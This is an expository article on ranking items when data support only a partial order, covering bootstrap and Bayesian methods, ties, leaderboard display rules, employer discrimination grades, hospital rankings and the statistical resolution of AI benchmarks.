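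To control the familywise error rate, the threshold has to rise with the number of possible claims. For A, B and C there are six possible claims, and dividing 5% among them gives a threshold of about 99.2%. "B above C" and "A above C" pass it but "A above B" does not, so the result matches the partial order from the Bradley-Terry tests. Ten resampled models are too few to measure support this finely, because their shares come in steps of 10%.

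### What later methods changed

One cycle anywhere raises the threshold for every pair, including pairs outside the cycle. *Label Ranking with Partial Abstention based on Thresholded Probabilistic Models* (Cheng, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) avoids this by calculating support from a fitted model. It uses the decision theorist Peter Fishburn's result that every threshold from 50% upwards gives a partial order if, whenever "a above b" and "b above c" both have more than 50% support, "a above c" has at least as much support as the weaker of the two.

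Two standard models, Plackett-Luce and Mallows, meet this condition. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists by picking the first item with a probability proportional to its strength, then the second from those that remain, and so on. The Mallows model has a central ranking, and other rankings become less probable the further they are from it. In a test on 5,000 customers' rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the 2010 method reached a completeness of at most about 0.4. The new method could order anywhere from none of the pairs to all of them, with somewhat better correctness.

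Thresholding a Plackett-Luce model gives a narrower range of partial orders because it can produce only semiorders. With four items, it can produce 14 of the 16 possible shapes. Scott and Suppes ruled out the other two, one of which is a chain of three established players with a newcomer who cannot be ranked against any of them.

"Support" also has a different meaning here. The 2012 method uses the predicted chance that a customer will rank one item above another, whereas the bootstrap measures how firmly the data establish which item is higher. If 56% of customers prefer A to B, more data will push the bootstrap support towards 100% but leave the predicted chance at 56%. With a threshold of 60%, the 2012 method would leave the pair unordered however many customers took part, because their tastes differ.

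Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking*, objected that users of the 2010 method had no principled way to choose the threshold, and that it needed many comparisons of every pair. The second objection holds if support is the share of direct comparisons, but not if it comes from rankings by trained models. Xu and his co-authors learn the threshold from people who answer "I can't decide". In their model, a judge perceives the difference between two scores plus some random noise:

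- above λ, the judge picks the first item
- below −λ, the judge picks the second item
- in between, the judge can't decide

The method estimates the scores and the margin λ together, and places one item above another if its estimated score is higher by more than λ. The resulting order is a semiorder, as defined by Luce. With Bradley-Terry noise and λ = 1, judges would be undecided about two items with equal scores 46% of the time.

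The Bradley-Terry version was compared with eight versions of the support threshold, using held-out answers as the truth. The paper's "correctness" is the share of ordered pairs that are right. On distorted copies of a photograph, the Bradley-Terry version ordered 93% of pairs and got 91% of those right, while the threshold versions ordered between 74% and 83% and got 91% to 92% of those right. On 261 universities, the Bradley-Terry version ordered 76% of pairs and got 76% of those right. Four of the threshold versions ordered slightly fewer pairs and got a slightly smaller share right. The other four ordered nearly all pairs but did little better than chance.

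The university data also show a weakness of learning from undecided answers. People clicked "I can't decide" in 1,603 of 11,012 answers, sometimes because the two universities seemed evenly matched and sometimes because they had not heard of one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this can make clearly different universities look incomparable.

In their error guarantee, the false discovery rate is the share of pairs declared incomparable that really differ by more than the margin. It does not count false claims of order. To guard against those, one has to use their stricter threshold, which adds an allowance for estimation error to λ. For 20 items, the guarantee then holds with a probability of about 90%.

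In a newer approach, described in *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025), the user chooses what share of pairs the software must order, and the error rate depends on that choice. The software estimates the chance that each of its orderings is wrong and passes the riskiest pairs to a human expert. This suits an employer who can pay for a fixed number of expert reviews. But the software must order the required share even if the data are poor.

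### When the partial order is itself the unknown

In the methods so far, a pair is left unordered because the evidence is weak, the contest is close or opinion is divided. A pair can also be unordered because the items are incomparable. Jiang and Nicholls (2024), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data*, give the example of a university department whose deputy head and academic administrator both answer to the head, but neither manages the other.

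Their method infers the partial order itself. It assumes that each observed list is chosen at random from the orders compatible with that partial order, with occasional errors. Without errors, if the partial order leaves two people unordered, each is equally likely to come first. Five lists that all put the same person first are then 32 times as likely if the partial order ranks that person above the other than if it leaves the pair unordered. If error-free lists put the two people in different orders, the partial order must leave them unordered.

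A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, a weighting of the partial orders before seeing the data. Equal weights favor short chains, because nearly all partial orders on a large set have a longest chain of exactly three items. Jiang and Nicholls instead give each person several hidden scores and place one person above another only if every score is higher. They adjust the number of scores and the correlation between a person's scores so that short and long chains are about equally likely.

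The result assigns each pair three probabilities, for above, below and no order. Probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90% are evidence that no order exists, while 35%, 35% and 30% mean that the data provide very little information about the pair. Bootstrap support cannot distinguish these two situations because its two shares always add up to 100%.

The answers depend heavily on the assumption about errors. When each list has only two names, the method assumes that every ordered pair has the same chance of appearing the wrong way round. For A, B and C, with equal prior weight on the 19 partial orders and on every error rate up to 50%, this assumption makes "A above C" almost certain and gives "B above C" a probability of about 70%. But "A above B", which had 97% bootstrap support, has a probability of only about 30%, with the remaining 70% on A and B having no order between them.

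More data would widen the disagreement. If the same percentages held over 10,000 comparisons of each pair, A's 56% share against B would be 12 standard deviations above even, and any test would place A above B. The Bayesian model, however, would become almost certain that A and B have no order. It uses one error rate for every arrow, and it fits the data better if the 56% pair is treated as even than if that pair shares a rate with the 60% and 70% pairs. A missing arrow in such a model therefore reflects a real lack of order only if the errors behave as assumed, which is more plausible for people lining up by rank than for chess players.

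### Bishops, sounds and computer tasks

Jiang and Nicholls apply their method to witness lists from English royal documents, in which bishops appear roughly in order of standing. The lists from 1131 to 1133 name 15 bishops in 21 documents. Henry of Winchester and Gilbert of London appear in both orders. They may have had no order between them, or been equals, or Henry may once have arrived late. The lists alone cannot distinguish the first two possibilities, because a tied pair and an unordered pair produce the same lists, so any finding of a tie depends partly on the prior.

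The longest chain contained about nine of the 15 bishops on average, well short of a complete order. The partial order models also predicted the lists better than models based on complete orders. For the 1131 to 1133 lists, the best partial order model had a predictive score of −48 and the best alternative had a score of −73, with standard errors of about 10 and 13. The gap was smaller for an earlier period with 13 lists. One version of the model estimated an error rate of around 30%, which conflicts with historians' expectation of few errors in documents about valuable property.

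The diagrams include every arrow with a probability above 20%, a threshold that worked well in simulations based on these data. Some of the arrows shown may therefore have a probability below 50%. Those above 90% are red.

A low threshold makes sense when missing an arrow does more harm than adding an unnecessary one. In *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) infer which steps of a computing task must come before others from records of AI agents completing it. An unnecessary arrow only stops two steps from running at the same time, whereas a missing one can crash the task. They therefore draw an arrow when its probability reaches one third. With three possible states, this usually picks the most probable one, but it errs on the side of including an arrow, so one with a 35% probability goes in even if "no order" has 60%.

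Pairwise data are difficult for these models. In *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of judges ranking ten items. When each list contained all ten items, 81% of the arrows in the estimated orders were correct, compared with 34% when each list contained only two. Much of this difference is due to the amount of data, since a list of ten holds 45 comparisons and a list of two holds one.

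They also analysed 1,380 comparisons of 12 sounds by 46 listeners. About 80% of the listeners gave some cyclic answers. Their model sorted the listeners into five groups, each with its own partial order, and predicted the answers better than two models that used complete orders. The better predictions are good evidence against one strict order per group, but weaker evidence for any particular arrow in the partial orders, because a model can predict well even if many of its arrows are wrong.

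Fitting is also slow. Li, Nicholls and their co-authors say their preferred models are practical only for lists of up to about 20 items. *A Differentiable Bayesian Relaxation for Latent Partial-Order Inference* (2026) replaces the all-or-nothing rule for arrows with a smooth approximation to speed up the search.

Incomparability can be treated as a fact without a prior. Klukowski (2014), in *Estimation of the partial order on the basis of pairwise comparisons*, lets judges answer "not comparable" and chooses the partial order that contradicts the fewest answers. This finds the true order if every pair gets enough independent comparisons and each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Judges must therefore recognise incomparable pairs more than half the time.

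Applying a Bayesian threshold to each arrow separately does not limit the chance that at least one arrow in the diagram is false. Among 20 arrows that each have a 95% probability, one is expected to be false even if the model and prior are right. To limit the chance of any false arrow to 5%, an analyst can choose arrows that appear together in at least 95% of the sampled orders. For A, B and C, under the same error model and prior, only "A above C" qualifies. This 95% is a probability given the model and prior, whereas the tests limit how often false claims occur in repeated samples, whatever the true order is.

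## Rankings that group unresolved items as ties

Most published rankings cannot show a partial order. School report cards give grades, and some leaderboards let several items share a place. These formats allow ties but require a position for every item, even one that the data could not order against its neighbours. A common solution is to put unresolved items in the same group. With three or more items, this can add comparisons that the data do not support, even though it looks cautious.

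### Where B can go

The argument against this practice has four premises:

1. The direct tests on A, B and C support "A above C" and no other comparison.
2. In a ranking with ties, any two items either share a group or have one in a higher group than the other.
3. If A's group is above C's, then B is strictly above C, strictly below A, or both.
4. A faithful report contains every supported comparison and no unsupported ones.

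So no ranking with ties can represent these data accurately. The third premise is the least obvious, but we can check it case by case, because B has only five possible positions once A is ranked above C.

| Position of B | Ranking | Unsupported comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Above A | B, then A, then C | B above A, B above C |
| Level with A | A and B, then C | B above C |
| Between A and C | A, then B, then C | A above B, B above C |
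| Level with C | A, then B and C | A above B |
| Below C | A, then C, then B | A above B, C above B |

Three items can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed. Five of these rankings place A above C. The other eight omit this result, which is the strongest in the data, with A winning 70 of 100 comparisons against C. Seven of those eight also include a comparison that the data do not support. The eighth ties all three items, so it makes no unsupported comparisons.

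Every unsupported comparison in the table is between groups, so reading a shared group as "not separated" rather than "equal" would not remove any of them. It would, though, remove any false claim that A equals B.

The fourth premise is easier to dispute. "B above C" may well be true, since B won 60 of 100 comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model supports it. An analyst could accept one probable but unproven comparison to get a simpler summary. Defences of grouping are mostly about when this is worthwhile.

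Grouping unresolved items as ties loses no information if being unresolved is transitive, meaning that whenever x is unresolved against y, and y against z, x is also unresolved against z. The items then fall into groups whose members are all unresolved against each other, and any two items from different groups have a supported order. This order is the same whichever members are compared. If x is above y, and w is in x's group, then y can't be above w, because x would then be above w too. So listing the groups from top to bottom reproduces the partial order exactly. If the condition fails, some three items have the same pattern as A, B and C, and no ranking with ties matches the partial order.

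The share of partial orders that meet the condition falls sharply as the number of items grows, from 13 of the 19 on three items to about one in 65,000 on ten. Partial orders from real data are not random draws, but even the one for the five commuting zones fails the condition. Jordan is unresolved against Gordon, Trenton and Albany, while Gordon and Trenton are both above Albany. Any grouping that keeps Gordon and Trenton above Albany has to put Jordan either above Albany or below both Gordon and Trenton.

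### Shared places on a leaderboard

A simple display rule gives each item this place:

place = 1 + number of items shown to be above it

For the three items, this gives A first, B first and C second. A reader will naturally conclude that B is above C, although the tests did not establish that. An equally reasonable rule would give each item its worst possible rank, which would put A second and B and C joint third. B now seems level with C and below A. The data are the same in both cases, so B's apparent standing comes entirely from the rule.

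The first rule also favors items whose positions are uncertain. A new item with almost no comparisons ranks joint first because no other item has been shown to be above it.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, used this rule until November 2025. LMArena acknowledged that the rule tended to place models with wide confidence intervals too high, and replaced it. Each model now has its own place, based only on its estimated score, so the main column has no ties. A rank spread beside it shows the best and worst ranks the model's interval allows. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists no further change to the rule up to late October 2026.

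The top of Arena's full table of text models in mid-November 2026 shows the effect of the change. The last column applies the old rule to the same figures.

| Place | Model | Score | Rank spread | Place under old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1526 ± 10 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1522 ± 5 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 |
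| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ± 6 | 3 to 10 | 3 |

Gemini 4 Carbon, Muse Wonder and Claude Opus 5.5 follow the same pattern as A, B and C. Carbon's interval lies entirely above Opus 5.5's, but Muse Wonder's overlaps both. The old rule would have ranked Muse Wonder joint first and Opus 5.5 third, although those two models' scores are four points apart and each is uncertain by six.

Further down, two models both score 1485. One has about 44,000 votes and a margin of 4 points, and the other has about 4,000 votes and a margin of 10. The old rule would have ranked the model with fewer votes 9th and the other 13th.

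The new display avoids this problem, but it presents a strict total order first and leaves readers to work out how much of it the data support. The main list on Arena's (2026) overview page for 22 November gives each model a place, a score and two cost figures. Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder both score 1,512, yet one is third and the other fourth. The spreads in the full table are more informative, although Carbon and Opus 5.5 would be tied under Arena's rule that overlapping spreads mean a tie.

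### Several groupings of one partial order

If a ranking must have ties, we can at least ask which groupings are reasonable. Sankaran, Karlsson and Bientinesi (2024) faced this problem in *Ranking with Ties based on Noisy Performance Data*, where they compared the running times of computer programs. They ran ten versions of one calculation ten times each and called one version faster than another if the middle half of its times lay entirely below the middle half of the other's. The first version was faster than the fourth, but the third overlapped both.

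They accept a grouping if it meets three conditions:

- No item is in a lower group than an item it is better than.
- For every two neighbouring groups, at least one item in the higher group is better than at least one item in the lower group.
- Any two items in the same group are connected by a chain of unresolved pairs.

The second condition prevents a boundary that no comparison supports, and the third prevents the analyst from tying everything. If being unresolved is transitive, only one grouping meets all three conditions. For A, B and C, three of the 13 possible rankings meet them: all three items tied, A and B above C, and A above B and C. Tying all three discards the supported comparison, A above C, and each of the other two rankings adds an unsupported one. The conditions rule out the worst rankings, but the data give no basis for choosing among these three.

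Sankaran and colleagues offer three procedures for choosing a grouping. The simplest gives each item a level equal to the length of the longest chain of supported comparisons leading down to it. A and B have nothing above them, so they are at level 0, and C is at level 1. Counting chains up from the bottom would put B with C. For the commuting zones, counting from the top puts Linton first, then Gordon, Trenton and Jordan together, and then Albany, which places Jordan above Albany without evidence for that order.

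The old leaderboard rule can do worse than the longest-chain procedure because it counts the items above each item rather than the steps in a chain. Suppose P and Q are both above X, only P is above Y, and the other pairs are unresolved. The longest-chain procedure ties X and Y because each is one step from the top. The counting rule puts Y second and X third, even though the comparison between them is unresolved.

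A gap in this kind of data also means something different from a gap in the tests on A, B and C. More runs would measure the middle half of a program's times more accurately but would not make it narrower. Two programs can therefore stay unordered however many times they are run, even if their average speeds clearly differ, because each is sometimes faster than the other.

### Merging ranks to shorten the description

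Morel-Balbi and Kirkley skip the partial order and look for the most probable ranking with ties, given the wins and losses. In their model, all items in a rank have the same Bradley-Terry strength. Before seeing the data, they treat every number of ranks as equally likely, then every set of rank sizes, and then every way of assigning items to ranks. The most probable ranking is the one with the lowest cost:

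cost = log N + log C(N − 1, R − 1) + log(N! / (n_1! × … × n_R!)) + sum of log((σ_r + 1)² / σ_r) + misfit

Here N is the number of items, R is the number of ranks, n_r and σ_r are the size and strength of rank r, and C(N − 1, R − 1) is the number of ways to choose the sizes. The misfit is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed results. A ranking whose cost is one unit lower is about 2.7 times as probable.

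The quantity to minimize can be thought of as the length of a description of the data. More ranks take longer to describe but fit the results better. For 100 items, giving each its own rank adds at least 500 units to the length compared with putting them all in one rank, so the better fit has to save at least that much.

The search starts with every item in its own rank, in the order of the Bradley-Terry scores. It tries merging each pair of neighbouring ranks, makes the merge that gives the lowest objective value, refits the strengths, and repeats until one rank is left. It then returns the ranking with the lowest objective value among those it visited. This is fast, but it can miss the best ranking overall.

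For the 300 comparisons of A, B and C, the published formula gives these costs:

| Ranking | Cost |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 204.3 |
| A and B, then C | 204.5 |
| A, then B and C | 206.8 |
| All three tied | 210.4 |

The method therefore returns the strict order, even though the tests left A and B unresolved. Separating them improves the fit by about 1.7 units but incurs a penalty of about 1.4 for the extra strength. The strict order is only about 1.3 times as probable as the ranking with A and B tied, but the output would be the same if it were a million times as probable. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley note that sampling from all the probable rankings, instead of reporting only the best, would show how close the two are in probability.

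The first simulation had 50 players in three groups, with players in the same group equally strong. With very few matches, the method put everyone in one rank. With more, it found the three groups, and it needed fewer matches if the groups were further apart in strength. An ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking always had 50 places. In a second simulation, 150 players all had different strengths. The method still merged players into shared ranks, and the number of ranks grew very slowly as matches accumulated. So a tie in the output is not evidence that the players are equal. The merged ranking matched the true order better than the Bradley-Terry ranking whenever real groups existed, and worse when there were none.

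They then compared the two models on 21 real data sets. Merged ranks were the more probable description for nine and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for twelve. Some of the results are:

| Data | Items | Comparisons | Merged ranks | More probable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International football, separate entries | 2,204 | 7,438 | 1 | Merged ranks |
| The same matches, pooled over ten years | 288 | 7,438 | 6 | Bradley-Terry |
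| Professional tennis | 1,272 | 29,397 | 6 | Merged ranks |
| Hiring by computer science departments | 205 | 34,388 | 5 | Merged ranks |
| Tournament Scrabble | 587 | 23,477 | 2 | Bradley-Terry |
| Wolves | 15 | 10,382 | 10 | Bradley-Terry |

In the football data, the result depends heavily on the number of comparisons per item. The 2,204 entries, which appear to list each team separately for each year, all end up tied. When the same matches are pooled into 288 teams, they favour a strict order. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley conclude that sparse data support a single rank, denser data support several, and the densest support a full order. This is broadly right but not a precise rule, since the Scrabble players had fewer comparisons per pair than the computer science departments.

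In the tennis data, the strongest 15 players occupy three ranks, and more than 84% of players share the lowest rank. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley attribute this to knockout tournaments, which give the best players many more matches. More than a thousand professionals are unlikely to be equally good, so the lowest rank mostly contains players whose match results are not enough to rank them against each other.

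The paper uses the wolves to illustrate merging, stating that the evidence does not justify separating some of them. But in its own comparison, the Bradley-Terry model, which separates all 15 wolves, does better by 24 units.

The reason may be that the published formula penalises the order twice. There are 15! ways to assign 15 wolves to 15 ranks, which adds log 15!, or about 28 units. The strengths must also come in the same order as the ranks. Fifteen strengths drawn at random would do so with probability 1/15!, so the density for strengths known to be in order should be 15! times higher. The formula leaves out this factor, which would cancel the 28 units. In general, the factor for R ranks is R!, so leaving it out penalises rankings with many ranks more than the stated model requires. With the factor restored, the strict order of A, B and C would be about 3.9 times as probable as tying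 A and B, and some of the ties in the real data might disappear.

Other ways of forming ties require more choices from the user. One can tie items whose scores differ by less than a fixed amount, but this ignores how precise the scores are. The *ranking lasso* penalises differences between scores, which pulls similar scores together until they are equal, but the user has to set the size of the penalty. A Bayesian method by Pearce and Erosheva needs an expected number of groups and, according to Morel-Balbi and Kirkley, tends to favour groups of similar size. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley also tried an ordinary clustering method on the finished Bradley-Terry scores, and it found roughly the same number of groups however much data there was.

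### Grades from a loss function

A *loss function* assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake, so an analyst can choose the ranking with the lowest expected loss. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) used one in *A Discrimination Report Card* to grade large American employers. The grades are based on an experiment in which researchers sent about 84,000 fictitious job applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies between 2019 and 2021. Each application had a randomly assigned name that was distinctively Black or distinctively white, and the researchers recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

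Each company has an estimated gap between the contact rates for white and Black applicants. Many of these estimates are noisy, so Kline and colleagues estimate the distribution of true gaps across companies and use it as a prior. This approach, called *empirical Bayes*, gives, for each pair of companies, the probability that one discriminates more than the other.

Their loss function adds up the results over all pairs:

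loss = share of pairs in the wrong order − λ × share of pairs in the right order

Tied pairs count for nothing. Ranking a pair with a probability p of being right therefore yields an expected gain of λp − (1 − p), which is positive only if

p > 1 / (1 + λ)

At λ = 1, right and wrong orders count equally, and giving every company its own grade is usually best. Kline and colleagues set λ at 1/4, so a wrong order counts four times as much as a right one. A pair considered alone should then be ordered only if the probability that the order is right is above 80%.

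This threshold creates the same problem as with A, B and C. In an earlier draft, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) consider three companies whose estimated gaps are 2, about 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first has a 92% chance of being worse than the third. If the middle estimate is exactly 1, the chance is 76% for each neighbouring pair, which is too low to rank them. But treating both neighbouring pairs as ties would force a tie between the first and third, despite the 92% chance.

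The solution is to use an integer linear program to choose the best ranking that satisfies transitivity. For the three companies, ranking the 92% pair gains 0.152, and ranking a 76% pair loses 0.050. Tying all three gains nothing, the strict order gains 0.052, and tying the middle company with either neighbour gains 0.102. The best grading therefore ranks one 76% pair, even though it falls below the 80% threshold, because transitivity requires ranking at least one of those pairs if the 92% pair is ranked.

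A company with more than an 80% chance of being worse than each of the others always receives the worst grade alone. A group of companies always shares the worst grade if each member has more than an 80% chance of being worse than each company outside the group, and no member has more than an 80% chance of being worse than another member.

Kline and colleagues graded 97 of the companies on race and on gender, with and without using each company's industry as extra information. The first three columns of figures are theirs. The last two can be calculated from those three, because the rank correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

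| Report card | Grades | Rank correlation | Wrong order, of all pairs | Pairs given different grades | Wrong order, of those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3 | 0.21 | 3.9% | 29% | 14% |
| Race, with industry | 4 | 0.46 | 5.6% | 57% | 10% |
| Gender | 4 | 0.12 | 1.8% | 16% | 12% |
| Gender, with industry | 5 | 0.16 | 1.0% | 18% | 6% |

The headline error rates are low partly because most pairs are tied, and a tied pair can't be in the wrong order. The first report card ranks about 1,340 of the 4,656 pairs formed by its 97 companies, and about 180 of those rankings, or one in seven, are expected to be wrong. A familywise method would aim for a 95% chance of no errors and would rank far fewer pairs. The grades are still informative about the extremes. Companies with the worst race grade contacted white applicants an estimated 24% more often on average, compared with 3% for companies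 with the best grade.

Kline and colleagues also justify the 80% threshold by imagining readers who must choose the less discriminatory of two companies. If the grades differ, everyone follows them. If the grades are equal, informed readers choose correctly and the rest guess. If 60% of readers are informed, 80% choose correctly when the companies are tied (the 60%, plus half of the other 40%), so a ranking has to be right more than 80% of the time to do better than a tie.

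This explains why a tie can be more useful than a good guess, but 60% seems high for this subject. Kline and colleagues say that the public has little scientific information about how particular companies behave. If no reader were informed, λ would be 1 and the best report would rank the companies as finely as possible. Ties for uninformed readers can be defended only by arguing that a false accusation does more harm than a missed one, or that people read too much into fine distinctions.

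The loss function justifies leaving pairs unranked but not grouping the items. The strict comparisons in any ranking with ties form a partial order, so if the loss depends only on those comparisons, the best partial order must do at least as well as the best set of grades. For the three companies, a partial order could keep the 92% comparison and leave the other two pairs open, gaining 0.152 instead of 0.102. Only a benefit outside the loss function, such as being easier to read, can make up for the 0.050 lost by using grades.

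### When groups are a good summary

Grouping unresolved items as ties makes a ranking easier to read. Kline and colleagues point out in their 2023 draft that many people struggle to draw conclusions from estimates and standard errors, and often overreact or underreact to statistical evidence. A list of four grades is also much easier to publish than a Hasse diagram of 97 companies.

This defence is strongest when people act on whole groups. With industry included, nine companies received the worst race grade and eleven the best, and a researcher could compare the two sets to see which hiring practices go with small gaps. Sankaran and colleagues also use their groups to look for what makes some programs faster. A few misplaced items would weaken the contrast but not eliminate it. The defence is much weaker for a company just on the wrong side of a boundary, which may lose applicants because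 of a comparison that the data barely support. Kline and colleagues reduce this risk by printing each company's estimated gap, its uncertainty and a finer ranking beside the grade.

Sometimes the items really are equal or nearly equal. Kline and colleagues also graded the 76 first names used in their applications by how often employers responded. The method produced two groups, which closely matched the split between Black and white names but not between men's and women's names. In the 2023 draft, they estimate that contact rates had a standard deviation of about 1.0 percentage points across all the names and 1.1 points across the four combinations of race and sex. These estimates suggest that names within a combination differed little. Employers were responding to what the names signalled, which is a reason for the groups that doesn't depend on the grading method. There is no similar reason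 to think that a thousand tennis players are equal.

A group can also be accurate if its label describes each item separately. For example, "A and B could be first, and C could not" follows from the one supported comparison, "A above C". The old leaderboard rule always identified this top group correctly, because it gave an item place 1 exactly when nothing was shown to be above it. The rule would have been a reasonable way to publish a list of contenders. The problem was that it also numbered the lower places, which suggested that B was better than C when the data showed only that A was better than C.

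## How much order real data support

Published analyses that test every pair range from supporting almost no comparisons to supporting a complete order. The same items can produce both extremes when researchers measure them in two ways.

### Countries and commuting zones

PISA, the OECD's school test, supports a good deal of order. Mogstad and colleagues calculated simultaneous 95% rank intervals for the 36 OECD countries with reading scores. The top five and bottom five are:

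| Country | Average score | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 523 | 1 to 6 |
| Canada | 520 | 1 to 7 |
| Finland | 520 | 1 to 7 |
| Ireland | 518 | 1 to 8 |
| Korea | 514 | 1 to 12 |
| Slovakia | 458 | 30 to 34 |
| Greece | 457 | 29 to 34 |
| Chile | 452 | 32 to 34 |
| Mexico | 420 | 35 to 36 |
| Colombia | 412 | 35 to 36 |

Estonia's worst possible rank is 6, so the data place it above 30 of the other 35 countries, but they do not show that it is first, because six countries could be. Seven countries could be in the top three, and five could be in the bottom three. Lowering the confidence level to 50% removes only one country from the top-three list and none from the bottom-three list, because most of the countries on each list are well separated from the rest.

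Mogstad and colleagues also ranked American commuting zones by upward mobility, using estimates that Raj Chetty and co-authors made from tax records. A zone's score is the average national income percentile that children from poorer families reached in their thirties. Among the 50 most populous zones, scores run from the 46th percentile in San Francisco to the 36th in Charlotte. San Francisco and Salt Lake City each rank between 1 and 4, and Charlotte and Atlanta each rank between 48 and 50. A reader interested only in San Francisco's rank can use the narrower interval for a single item, which puts it first or second.

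These scores describe how children turned out, but they do not show that growing up in San Francisco helped them, since families there may differ from families elsewhere. Chetty and Nathan Hendren therefore used families who moved to estimate the effect of each extra year that a child spends in a zone. Those estimates support almost no ordering of the same 50 zones. Seattle has the highest estimate and a rank interval of 1 to 44, so the data place only six zones below it. New Orleans has the lowest estimate and could rank anywhere from 3 to 50. Any of the 50 zones could be among the top five. Even a set that needs to contain the true top five only 5% of the time excludes just eight zones. Parents deciding where to live would care more about these effects than about the descriptive scores, but the ranking by effect is much less certain.

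The descriptive ranking also becomes much less informative when it includes all 741 zones. The larger number of comparisons explains only part of this. Under a Bonferroni correction, going from 50 zones to 741 would raise the threshold from about 4.1 standard errors to 5.2. Smaller zones have less precise estimates, and with 741 zones the same margin of error spans many more ranks.

Mogstad and colleagues found that the intervals for Census tracts, which have between 2,500 and 7,500 residents, were far too wide to support any conclusions about rank. But an experiment in Seattle and King County used tract estimates to help low-income families move to "high-opportunity" tracts, those with estimated mobility in the county's top third. A high estimate may still be a family's best available guide, but the label can reflect noise.

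### Dutch hospitals

Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, studied 9,489 patients who had surgery for an abdominal aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. The patients were treated at 64 Dutch hospitals, mostly between 2012 and 2016. The analysis excluded hospitals with few patients, leaving 61, and adjusted for each patient's condition before surgery.

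To summarise the results, Al Mohamad and colleagues use a measure they call *rankability*:

rankability = 1 − (sum over items of worst rank − best rank) / (n(n − 1))

The difference between an item's worst and best ranks is the number of items it is unresolved against. Rankability is therefore the share of all pairs that the data put in order.

For deaths within 30 days, the rankability was 0.002 at a joint 95% level. Only three or four of the 1,830 pairs of hospitals could be ordered, so practically any hospital could have held any rank. Deaths are too rare to be a reliable measure of a single hospital. The average hospital had about 150 patients. If 5% of them died, that would be seven or eight deaths, and chance alone could easily make it four or twelve.

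The same hospitals differed more clearly in their choice between a minimally invasive procedure through the groin and an open operation. The rankability was 0.149, or about 270 pairs, and 17 of the 61 hospitals could be first. But "first" on this measure means having the strongest preference for one type of surgery, which is not the same as providing the best care.

Al Mohamad and colleagues give two possible explanations for the mortality result: the hospitals may be equally good, or the data may be too weak to show which are better. The method is also stricter than it needs to be. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained all the true ranks 99% or 100% of the time, so a sharper method might order more pairs.

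### AI benchmarks

An AI model's benchmark score is noisy because a different set of questions would have given a different score, and because the model may answer the same question differently each time. Two studies from 2026 each deal with one of these sources of noise.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool. For each pair of models, Kotawala calculates how many questions a benchmark would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the observed one, using a test at the 5% level:

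questions needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / gap)²

Here σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores. A benchmark with fewer questions than this cannot resolve the gap. This criterion requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, so a statistically significant gap can still fall short.

The first data set has five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which the Open LLM Leaderboard tested on four benchmarks. Comparing every pair of models on each benchmark gives 40 comparisons, and in 11 of them the data don't support ranking one model above the other.

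| Gap in percentage points | Comparisons | Below resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Over 15 | 6 | 0 |

Correcting for 40 comparisons raises the total from 11 to 14. Six of the seven pairs with gaps of up to two points also show no significant difference on any of four ordinary significance tests. The seventh pair is Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, which differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions. One standard test gives p = 0.049 and another gives p = 0.054, so whether the gap is significant depends on the test used. HellaSwag has only about half the questions needed to detect this gap.

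Kotawala also examined the ten highest-scoring models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 difficult exam questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours (0.08, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.86 points) are too small for the benchmark to resolve. Resolving a 0.91-point gap between one pair takes 4,628 questions, while a 1.88-point gap between another takes 5,786. The smaller gap needs fewer questions because the models in that pair get mostly the same questions right, which reduces the noise in the difference between them. Correcting for all 45 pairs among the ten models would roughly double the number of questions needed, which by these figures would leave the 1.88-point gap just short of being resolved too.

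Evaluators can reduce the other kind of noise by rerunning the same benchmark. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* ran four benchmarks 20 times with ten open models. It tests which model would score higher on average on those exact questions. The familywise error rate is 5%, even if someone checks the results after every run.

| Benchmark | Scored items | Pairs ordered, of 45 | Unresolved |
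|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 12,032 | 45 | None |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 42 | 5th, 6th and 7th against each other |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 160 | 42 | 1st and 2nd, 5th and 6th, 8th and 9th |
| ACEBench (use of software tools) | 223 | 42 | 1st and 2nd, 3rd and 4th, 8th and 9th |

The MMLU-Pro order is complete even though two neighbouring models are only 0.65 points apart. This is compatible with Kotawala's finding that four of nine neighbouring gaps fall short, because the two results involve different models and the complete order applies only to these 12,032 questions. A new set of questions might reverse some of the close pairs. The order is also complete only if any lead counts, and two pairs become unresolved if a lead has to exceed one point.

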